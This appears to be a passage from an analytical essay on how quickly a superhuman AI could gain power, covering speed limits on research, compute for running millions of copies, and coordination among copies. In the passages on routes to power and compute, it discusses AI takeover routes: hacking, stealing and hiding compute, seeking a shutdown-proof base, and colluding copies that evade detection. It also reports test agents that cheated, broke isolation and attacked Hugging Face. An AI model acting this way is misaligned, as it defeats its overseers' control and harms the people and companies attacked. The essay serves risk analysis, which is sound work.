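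Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the transformative effects of AI will arrive "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that there are speed limits at every stage, from inventing a method to making products with it and getting people to use them. He also argues that slow adoption slows innovation, because AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades. A developer has to put cars on real roads to discover what goes wrong there, but can't safely put many on the road before fixing those problems.

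Narayanan also compares AI to the electrification of factories. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else alone, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around a separate motor for each machine.

This is a good reason to expect that an owned AI won't quickly gain influence through ordinary use in the economy. It is a weaker limit on an AI that is trying to gain power, because such an AI needs only a few eager adopters who control something important, and they may adopt it much faster than average. For example, a government might take fifteen years to reorganise its tax office around AI while one of its ministers relies on an AI adviser from the first week.

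### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones (2026) makes a related argument about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He describes production as a chain of weak links, tasks that are all necessary and can't easily replace one another. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore accelerates sharply only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reads the essay as a strong case that AI will affect growth only modestly for a decade or two, even though Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

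Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put weak links into a formula. In its simplest version, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1. With an infinite amount of every task but one, total output is then just the output of that one task.

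Amdahl's law turns out to be a special case. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If Y₁ and Y₂ are both 2, then Y is 1. An infinite amount of the first task raises Y only to 2, the limit that Amdahl's law gives for p = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti fit a fuller model to US data and project it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these figures preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call heroic.

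Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than people at AI companies. Critics of Jones can accept that weak links exist but argue that AI will soon take them over too. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because of earlier automation. A superhuman AI as defined here would do nearly all cognitive tasks, so the remaining weak links would be physical work, waiting, and decisions that people insist on making themselves.

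Economic growth is also a poor guide to power. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/2, an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2% richer. But someone who controlled all the software that banks, hospitals and power stations already use would have enormous power over the country, because none of them can work without it.

Jones also notices that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can ruin the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A bank needs all of its departments to work, so the failure of its payment system alone may be enough to stop it. An AI could therefore gain power through threats and sabotage much sooner than through production.

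### Ways to shorten the waits

Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of 1,024 bottles is contaminated, and a test that detects a single drop of the contaminant takes a day. Testing one bottle at a time could take almost three years. Testing a mixture of drops from half of the bottles shows which half contains the contaminated one. Repeating this each day with the remaining bottles finds it in ten days.

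A still better method takes one day. The tester numbers the bottles in binary, so that each has a ten-digit label of zeros and ones, and makes ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture gets a drop from every bottle whose label has a one in that place. The ten results all arrive the next day, and together they give the label of the contaminated bottle. A cleverer method can therefore cut the work from years to a day, but it can't cut it further unless someone invents a quicker test.

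Real research is rarely this tidy, but Amodei gives reasons to think that a lack of ideas often holds it back more than a lack of time. The same few scientists tend to make several of the major discoveries, which suggests that these come from skill rather than long searches. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes, even though no experiment had to run that long. Bostrom's answer to Lee, that a smarter designer could choose designs that need little testing, relies on the same idea.

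Waits can also run in parallel. Edison could have tested all 1,600 of his materials at once if he had owned 1,600 sets of equipment. An AI that did this would need more money instead of more time, and money may be no easier to get. Steps also can't run in parallel when each depends on the one before. Ten three-month animal experiments can be done in three months if they are independent, but they take two and a half years if each needs the previous one's result.

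Robots shorten the gaps between steps in an experiment. A laboratory whose staff work 40 hours a week stands idle for the other 128, so one that runs around the clock can do about four times as much. According to a 2023 report, an automated laboratory in Berkeley made more than two target materials a day for 17 days, although other chemists disputed whether the materials were new. Automation helps most where people spend their time moving samples and setting up equipment. It doesn't speed up a cell culture that needs two weeks to grow, and building the robots also takes time.

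Amodei suggests that, given more time, an AI could develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or help to create jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy. He expects such constraints to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, though the laws of physics will remain. If he is right, p rises over time, and an estimate based on today's waits understates what an AI could do after spending a few years shortening them.

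### Evidence from software

Programming should involve little waiting, because a computer can run a program as soon as someone has written it. Three studies from 2026 show how much AI has sped up programming and what still takes time.

The fastest case is in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which bought it. He used about 64 instances of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's tests on six types of computer. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the work roughly 33 times faster. The translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

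Bun suited this approach unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the instances could use an existing test suite with over a million checks to find out within minutes whether a change worked. Even so, they sometimes had to wait for the machine. Sumner had left the disk on a slow setting, so one slow file search could freeze the machine for minutes. He also told the instances that were translating files not to run the compiler or any other slow command.

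After the 11 days, the release was delayed mainly because people needed time to become confident in the result. Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version on 14 May but did not feel ready to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. According to Willison (2026), Bun still offered the Rust version only as a "canary", or trial version, on 19 July.

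Adding this wait to the formula cuts the speed-up from 33 to less than 6. The work took 77 days from its start to 19 July, and the human engineers would have taken 431 days if they had also needed 66 days of checking after their year of work. This is a rough estimate, because the team also used those weeks to make improvements, and Anthropic had put the new version into one of its own products by 17 June. An AI that didn't care about breaking other people's programs could have released the new version in May.

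He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a whole software company. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured in pull requests. These are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged into it. The study covers 802 developers, who had AI tools without spending limits. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that was merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so the number of merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled too.

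The increase took ten months, even under these favourable conditions. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then grew as the developer gained experience. The benefit was much smaller in old code than in new code. This supports Narayanan's view that people and organisations take time to learn to use AI. But AI caused only part of the doubling. The main estimate of its effect is a 46% increase, and the developers chose for themselves when and how much to use it.

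Human review was the bottleneck at this company. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. The company then moved much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

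Human review was slowing the AI down, so the company did less of it. The developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so the decision may have been sensible. But human review also gives the company some control over what its AI does. An employer who wants to remove the delay will often give up some of that control too, even if the AI doesn't ask for it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. With the most autonomous AI tools, coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%. Quartz (2026) reports that the gains shrank even more sharply with conversational assistants, from 741% more lines of code to only 65% at a later stage.

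*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* attributes the difference to weak links, since humans still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. If we treat 180% more coding activity as coding 2.8 times faster, a 30% rise in releases corresponds to a p of about 0.36. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56% unless the other steps also changed. That p applies when developers still decide what to build, check it and approve it. A superhuman AI working for itself could do all of this, so its p for the same software would be much higher.

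### Which routes to power are mostly thinking

An AI's possible routes to power differ greatly in p. This table gives only rough judgements because nobody has measured p for any of them.

| Route | Share of thinking | Waits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | High | Slow networks, and waiting for a person to make a mistake |
| Writing software for its own use | High | Running long tests |
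| Trading | High at first | Market hours, and time for capital to grow |
| Developing better AI | Medium to high | Training runs that last weeks or months |
| Persuading many people online | Medium | People reading, replying and changing their minds |
| Designing a weapon | Medium to high | Tests that simulation can't replace |
| Producing a weapon | Low | Equipment, materials and manufacturing |
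| Building factories or data centres | Low | Construction, deliveries and permits |
| Winning office or running institutions | Low | Elections, appointments and trust |

The routes with a high p are mostly digital, and they also need the least property and legal standing. An AI that breaks into a bank's computers doesn't have to sign a contract or wait for a delivery. The earlier Manhattan Project calculations treated the whole project as mental work, an assumption that would be much more accurate for a hacking campaign than for building a bomb.

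The low-p routes matter most for keeping power. Computers break down and need replacing, power stations need fuel, and an AI would need machines that can do such work before it could do without people's help. So an AI might gain access to many systems in days and still need years to become independent of the people who maintain them. During those years, people would have some leverage over it, unless it could threaten or persuade them to keep working.

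Even on the fast routes, the AI has to move faster than the people who might stop it. Suppose a plan would take a human team 200 days. At 50 times human speed, the AI needs about 6 days if p, the share of the work that speeds up, is 0.99, 43 days if p is 0.8 and 102 days if p is 0.5. A government that takes 30 days from the first warning to effective action would be far too late in the first case, but could act in time in the other two if the warning came early.

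The government's response also has its own p. AI advisers could help officials understand the warning faster, but ministers would still have to meet, agencies would have to agree and a court might have to issue an order. A government can remove some of these delays in advance, for example by deciding who may order a data centre to shut down and what evidence they need. If that cut its response time from 30 days to 3, the government could stop even the plan with a p of 0.99 about halfway through.

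## Copying: how many instances could run at once

An AI can get more thinking done in a day by running faster or by running more copies of itself. Copying doesn't shorten any single wait, but it lets the AI try a thousand designs in the time a person takes to try one.

A surgeon takes about thirty years to grow up and train, and a hospital that wants a second surgeon needs another person who has done the same. Training a model is also slow and expensive, but the developer does it only once and can then start another instance on idle chips within minutes. The developer can also stop instances and restart them a year later, and they will still have everything they learned in training.

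Copying a model doesn't produce the chips or electricity that each instance needs. The chips also have to hold the model in memory. A very large model may need a whole server to run even one instance, although that server can then run many at once.

### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay assumes a fairly modest AI. It can do anything that a person working remotely can do, but it is no cleverer than people. He supposes that it arrives around 2036 and adapts his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much compute such an AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Training the AI takes 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute that trained it could therefore run it for

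10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies a developer could run at once depends on how long its chips took to train the model. If training took a year, those chips could run 300 million copies. Training the same model in three months would take four times as many chips, which could run 1.2 billion.

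The inputs are guesses. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is ten times Karnofsky's, and using it alone would cut the number of copies to 30 million. But Karnofsky says that her central assumptions as a whole would give a higher number than his. In his calculation, a developer that needs more computing power to train the AI has more chips left to run it on.

Karnofsky expects the population to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, even if competition lowered each copy's earnings, and they could look for ways to run AI on less compute. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. We would have good reason to worry about such people even if none of them were geniuses.

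People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would first need a property where they were safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an AI headquarters. Human allies might rent it in return for money or promises, or because the AIs had deceived or threatened them. Or the copies could break into their own company's systems and make the servers appear to be doing the company's work. From a safe base, they could gather weapons and allies until attacking them became too risky. This all assumes the copies would act together.

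### Finding work for them

A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to decide what each should do, in what order, and who should check the results. This might be easy for a million drones watching a city, but it would be very hard for a million engineers designing one aircraft. AI managers could do much of the organising, and the company would probably have had years of practice with weaker models. Scientific research may also be easier to divide than most office work, because many teams can test different ideas separately.

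Turning the copies' discoveries into products would still face the delays described in the previous section, and the developer might have only a year or two before a rival had a comparable AI. But investors could advance money against a valuable patent, helping the developer buy more chips in the meantime.

Other countries would probably intervene. A government that expected its rival to gain hundreds of millions of scientists might try to steal the model, sabotage the data centres or cut off the supply of chips. The developer's own government would probably intervene too, and might put the copies to work on weapons and surveillance. Investors who expected the AI would already have driven up the prices of chips, power and land.

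These pressures make it less likely that one company would ever have 300 million copies to itself, but they don't make the copies any less dangerous. A government that feared an attack might keep its AI in fortified sites with their own power supply and a few isolated staff. Those same features would make the sites an excellent base for an AI acting against humans.

Karnofsky's conclusion also doesn't depend on there being 300 million copies. Three million would still outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, although only the soldiers would have weapons at first.

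### The sum with 2026 figures

The number of instances that a set of chips can run is

N = C / (f × r)

where C is the computation the chips do in an hour, f is the computation the model needs to write one token, and r is the number of tokens it writes to do an hour of a person's work. N counts copies that keep pace with a person. The same chips could instead run half as many copies at twice the speed, so the total amount of work is more informative than the number of copies.

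Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the growth of AI, gives rough figures from late 2025 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It estimates that OpenAI ran its models on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip at peak performance. Because running a model typically uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak, this hardware did about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. On a set of software tasks, the model wrote between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for every hour that a task would take a person.

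Epoch AI made a second estimate from the speed of human thought, which it put at about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

The largest single data centres now have more compute than that whole fleet. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 led Epoch AI's ranking by power, with about 946 megawatts. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 still has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI projects that it has about 1.1 million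 H100-equivalents from July 2026. If it is as efficient as OpenAI's fleet was, it does about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP an hour, which is enough to run the following numbers of instances.

| FLOP per token | 100,000 tokens per hour of human work | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 95 million | 9.5 million | 950,000 |
| 600 billion | 16 million | 1.6 million | 160,000 |
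| 6 trillion | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |

The bottom row shows a hypothetical model ten times larger than the highest guess for GPT-5, and the right-hand column shows one that reasons ten times longer. The estimates vary by a factor of about 6,000 across the table. Even this understates the computation needed for long reasoning, because each new token takes more work when the text before it is longer.

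The middle case, 600 billion FLOP per token and 1 million tokens, requires about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each instance, close to the 10^14 that Karnofsky assumed in 2022. The hardware differs much more, since a developer that could do his 10^30 FLOP in a year would have about 120 times the useful compute of Colossus 2.

The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, one site would reach Karnofsky's level in about four years, well before 2036. But in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that leading AI companies can keep growing at their recent pace for much longer. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, and it could keep rising fast enough only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

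Electricity is a constraint too. In the middle case, each instance at Colossus 2 uses about 600 watts before cooling. At that rate, 300 million instances would need about 180 gigawatts, more than a third of the electricity the United States uses on average. In the most favourable case in the table, they would need only about 3 gigawatts. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* similarly argues that whether energy becomes a serious bottleneck depends on how many tokens a unit of useful work takes, which nobody has measured well.

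All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled roughly 20 million H100s. In the middle case they could run about 29 million instances, which would work as many hours as about 130 million full-time workers. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI companies, which limits the number of workers to what today's customers would pay for.

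We can't yet place a superhuman AI in the table. It might well be larger than GPT-5 and reason for longer, but better methods could also let it do the same work with much less computation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about superhuman AI, expects very large savings. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The forecast sets aside another 35% for the copies' experiments. An AI that does AI research therefore competes for chips with its own experiments, and past a certain point the chips may be more useful for experiments than for additional copies.

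### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. An agent here is an instance that carries out a task over many steps.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In the middle case, those chips could run 1.7 million instances, so the 30,000 agents are less than 2% of the possible total. This comparison is rough, because most of the chips were being used for other work, such as training new models and serving customers, and Claude may need more compute than GPT-5 did. The 30,000 is the number of agents the company found useful for its own research that month, and the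 maximum could be far higher.

People could not have watched even this many agents directly. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, about one every 80 seconds per agent. Software screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If Anthropic ran 1.7 million agents under the same rules, nearly 3,000 cases a week would reach a human. A moderately large team could still read them all, but its control over the agents would depend on the software picking out the right cases.

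### Who controls the chips

A few companies own most of the compute that could run millions of instances. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though they used much of it for advertising, cloud customers and other purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute, and both were growing faster than the industry. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years.

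Epoch AI finds that these two companies own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon owns the data centre and Anthropic uses it. Either Amazon or Anthropic could stop the instances there, so an AI that wanted to keep them running against Anthropic's wishes would also have to prevent Amazon from shutting them down.

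The chips are also in short supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, and part of Colossus 2.

An owned AI may get millions of copies without paying for them, because its owner will run as many as are profitable. But the copies also work for the owner, so they add to the AI's power only if they use some of the hardware for their own ends, secretly or with the owner's permission.

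### Compute for an unowned AI

An AI that no one owns decides what its copies do, but it has to find chips to run them on. Suppose an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour. In the middle case, one instance then costs about $1.40 an hour, so an AI with $10,000 a month could run about ten. A million instances would cost about $12 billion a year and need nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. No cloud company would rent that much to a customer it knew nothing about, and an AI that spread the order over thousands of small accounts would need thousands of convincing identities.

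Using data centres abroad would help an AI somewhat. Most of the large ones that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, and Huawei's site at Horinger in China has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But Epoch AI estimates that one site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, which could run roughly 400,000 instances in the middle case.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies and start earning money. As it rented more servers, outsiders might mistake it for a group of people running a trading business.

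In 2026 most AI chips are already in use, so an AI that wants them has to outbid the companies queuing for them. It could do so only if it earned more from an hour of chip time than they did. A superhuman AI might manage that, at least until others had one too. But if governments restricted the most capable models without reducing the number of chips, demand would fall and chips would become cheaper for an AI that ignored the rules. Restrictions on models would therefore work better alongside checks on who is renting large amounts of compute.

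An AI that stole compute would avoid paying rent. In the middle case, 1% of Colossus 2, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents, would run about 16,000 instances and would cost about $190 million a year to rent. An AI that the company already runs there would have a much better chance of taking that share than an intruder would, because some of its activity on those chips is legitimate. It would still have to hide the loss from a company that was short of chips.

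## Coordination: whether many copies would act as one

An AI that had secretly taken enough chips to run 16,000 instances would still have to get them to work towards the same end. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes they would. A human organisation of that size puts much of its effort into getting people to work together, because it has to train them, pay them, settle their disputes and check what they do.

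### Why copies might work together easily

Copies of one model have the same skills, so they don't have to teach each other how to read a contract or write a program. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new instances can also begin with the same context, which is the text an instance is given when it starts work. A developer can give a thousand new instances the complete notes of a project at once, whereas a thousand new employees would need months to catch up and still wouldn't have read everything.

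Owned copies don't need pay, so they have no wages to negotiate. Trammell adds that they presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a competitor, as the OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. If all the copies want the same outcome, they have no reason to be rivals, and one could accept being shut down so that another could make better use of its chips.

### Whose success each copy wants

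Identical training doesn't guarantee identical aims, because some goals refer to whoever has them. If two copies of the chess program Stockfish play each other, they run the same code, but one tries to win as White and the other as Black. Such a goal is indexical, meaning that, like the word "I", it refers to something different for each copy that has it. A million copies would share one goal if they all wanted a certain hospital to run well, but they would have a million different goals if each wanted its own work to get the highest score.

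Arbel and colleagues think that copies of an AI may share identical goals, have competing ones, or be a mixture. An AI's goals depend partly on its training, but also on its instructions and the memories it has built up since it started. Two copies that start the day with the same goals could therefore become opponents if one spends it negotiating for a buyer and the other for the seller.

It is unclear which kind of goal today's training favours. Developers often reward a model for how well it does on a particular attempt at a task. This could give the model the goal of doing the task well or of getting a high score on its own attempt, and the two goals would look the same during training.

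Copies with indexical goals could still cooperate, as people with such goals do when they build companies and armies. But each copy would need to gain something by cooperating, so the copies would have to bargain after all. Copies that each want to keep running would also compete with one another for chips.

### Trust and shared mistakes

Copies that share a goal still have to find out that they share it. An instance that receives a message from a supposed copy can't see who wrote it, and the writer might be a copy with different instructions or a person running a test. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to test and audit even the subagents they start themselves, which takes time and compute. If any copy can join a secret channel, an investigator can also join it by pretending to be a copy.

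Copies have an unusual advantage in coordinating. An instance can predict whether another will join a plan by working out what it would do in the same position, and if the two are nearly identical, the prediction will probably be right.

A conspiracy among copies that all decide alike could be much less likely to be exposed by one of its members. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan. If 1,000 participants decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. If the participants are copies that all decide alike, the chance stays at 99.9% however many there are. But their similarity also makes them easier to catch. A developer that tests one copy in a realistic trial learns roughly what all the others would do in that situation, though not what they would do if they realized it was a trial.

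Copies that decide alike also make the same mistakes. If reviewers each judge a plan correctly 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.9% of the time. A panel of 101 copies that all overlook the same flaws is still right only 70% of the time. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Trammell expects developers to learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones. That should make the teams better at research, but it would also make it harder for the copies to predict, and so to trust, one another.

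### What a million workers are worth

In a simple model of these losses, N workers are equivalent to N^λ workers who waste no effort on coordination or repeating each other's work. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means greater losses.

| λ | What a million instances are worth | Gain from doubling their number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 workers | 100% |
| 0.7 | about 15,800 workers | 62% |
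| 0.5 | 1,000 workers | 41% |

Human organisations suffer this loss too, so it reduces the copies' advantage by less than its size suggests. The earlier estimate that a million instances could do the work of the Manhattan Project in less than four months assumed a λ of 1. If λ is 0.7 for both the instances and the project's hundred thousand people, ten times as many workers get about five times as much done, and the work takes about seven months. If λ is 0.5 for both, it takes about eleven months. If the copies coordinate better than people, with a λ of 0.7 against 0.5, 3,700 of them can match the hundred thousand people.

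The model also suggests that an AI should run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose the chips that run a million instances at human speed could instead run 20,000 at 50 times that speed. A faster instance doesn't have to coordinate with itself, so the fast group is worth 50 × 20,000^λ workers. With a λ of 0.7, that comes to about 51,000, more than three times the figure for the million slower instances. The advantage disappears on work that is mostly waiting.

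Nobody has a good measurement of λ for AI workers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes diminishing returns to parallel labour in its model of AI that improves its own software. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, an online discussion of an earlier model of Davidson's, compares a λ of 0.7 with one of 0.1. At 0.1, a million researchers get only about four times as much done as one. The five-year delay in the title comes from the model's "best guess" settings, and a reader who tried other settings found a delay of two or three years. In that model, even a very severe penalty delayed full automation but did not prevent it, presumably because other factors, such as the supply of compute, kept growing.

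Trammell objects that in such models, research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many there are, they won't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the methods for dividing up and combining their work. If today's methods could keep only 50,000 AI researchers usefully busy (an invented figure), another 950,000 would add nothing until the methods improved.

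Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Its speed would depend on how quickly methods of coordination improve, which he says researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents start to duplicate work.

The value of λ must also vary widely between jobs, and should be far higher for watching a city than for designing one aircraft.

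### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of teams with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working either alone or in one of four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never talked to each other, and the system combined their results. In a centralised team, one agent gave out the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the task. A hybrid team had both a manager and some discussion. Teams and single agents got the same tools and roughly the same total computation.

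The table gives the change in success rate, relative to a single agent, for the best and the worst kind of team on five of the six sets.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, different agents could examine different sources at the same time, and a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. Teams divided these steps into pointless subtasks, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up their computation on messages.

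Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. A superhuman AI might still gain a lot from copies of itself, because that figure depends on how hard the tasks are, and the AI could not take control of a country alone.

Checking helped to contain mistakes. By one measure, coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures reflect the extra computation that the failures caused. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

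Because the budgets were equal, the study is a fair test of how to use a given amount of compute, but a poor guide to what more compute would do. An AI with thousands of idle chips could run several agents and give each a lot of time. It could also leave the Minecraft tasks to a single copy and use the others for something else.

Other studies examine why teams of AI agents fail. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of teams built with seven popular software frameworks. They found that the teams often did little better than simpler systems, and they identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), these failures come from poor team design, misunderstandings or conflicting objectives among the agents, and inadequate checking of results. Better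 instructions could fix many of these faults, so they may reflect how people set up teams in 2025 more than what copies of a superhuman AI could do.

Agents also agree too easily. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed team discussions on subjects such as medicine, finance and coding. Agents settled on an answer too early, ignored dissent and dropped correct answers that only a minority held. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Because the sample includes only failed discussions, it can't show how often discussion does more harm than good. The findings do suggest that a group of AIs could agree closely and still be wrong.

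These teams are tiny compared with a million copies, and larger teams are harder to coordinate. Frederick Brooks argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because each new person has to communicate with the others. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds something similar when AI agents build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams as coordination took up more of the work.

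Eight agents can form 28 pairs, while a million can form about 500 billion, so a million agents could not all talk to each other. They could form a hierarchy, as people do. If each manager supervises ten others, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. An 11% overhead is tolerable, but an instruction from the top has to pass through every layer. If each layer has a 5% chance of garbling it, about a quarter of the workers will receive a garbled version.

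### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents began cooperating without being asked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several of its models, in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

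OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and that these agents started looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up the main board and asked for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

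The agents then organised themselves. One that arrived about ten hours later complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and became the main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced to it. The agents also developed conventions for vetoing an action, calling a halt and showing which agent owned a task.

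Together the agents achieved things none could have done alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do that. However, some of these agents already expected to fail and had little to lose, and a general method of cheating would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the agents shared a goal, and stronger evidence that they didn't need one to cooperate, because hundreds of agents with separate aims worked together for days once they faced the same obstacle.

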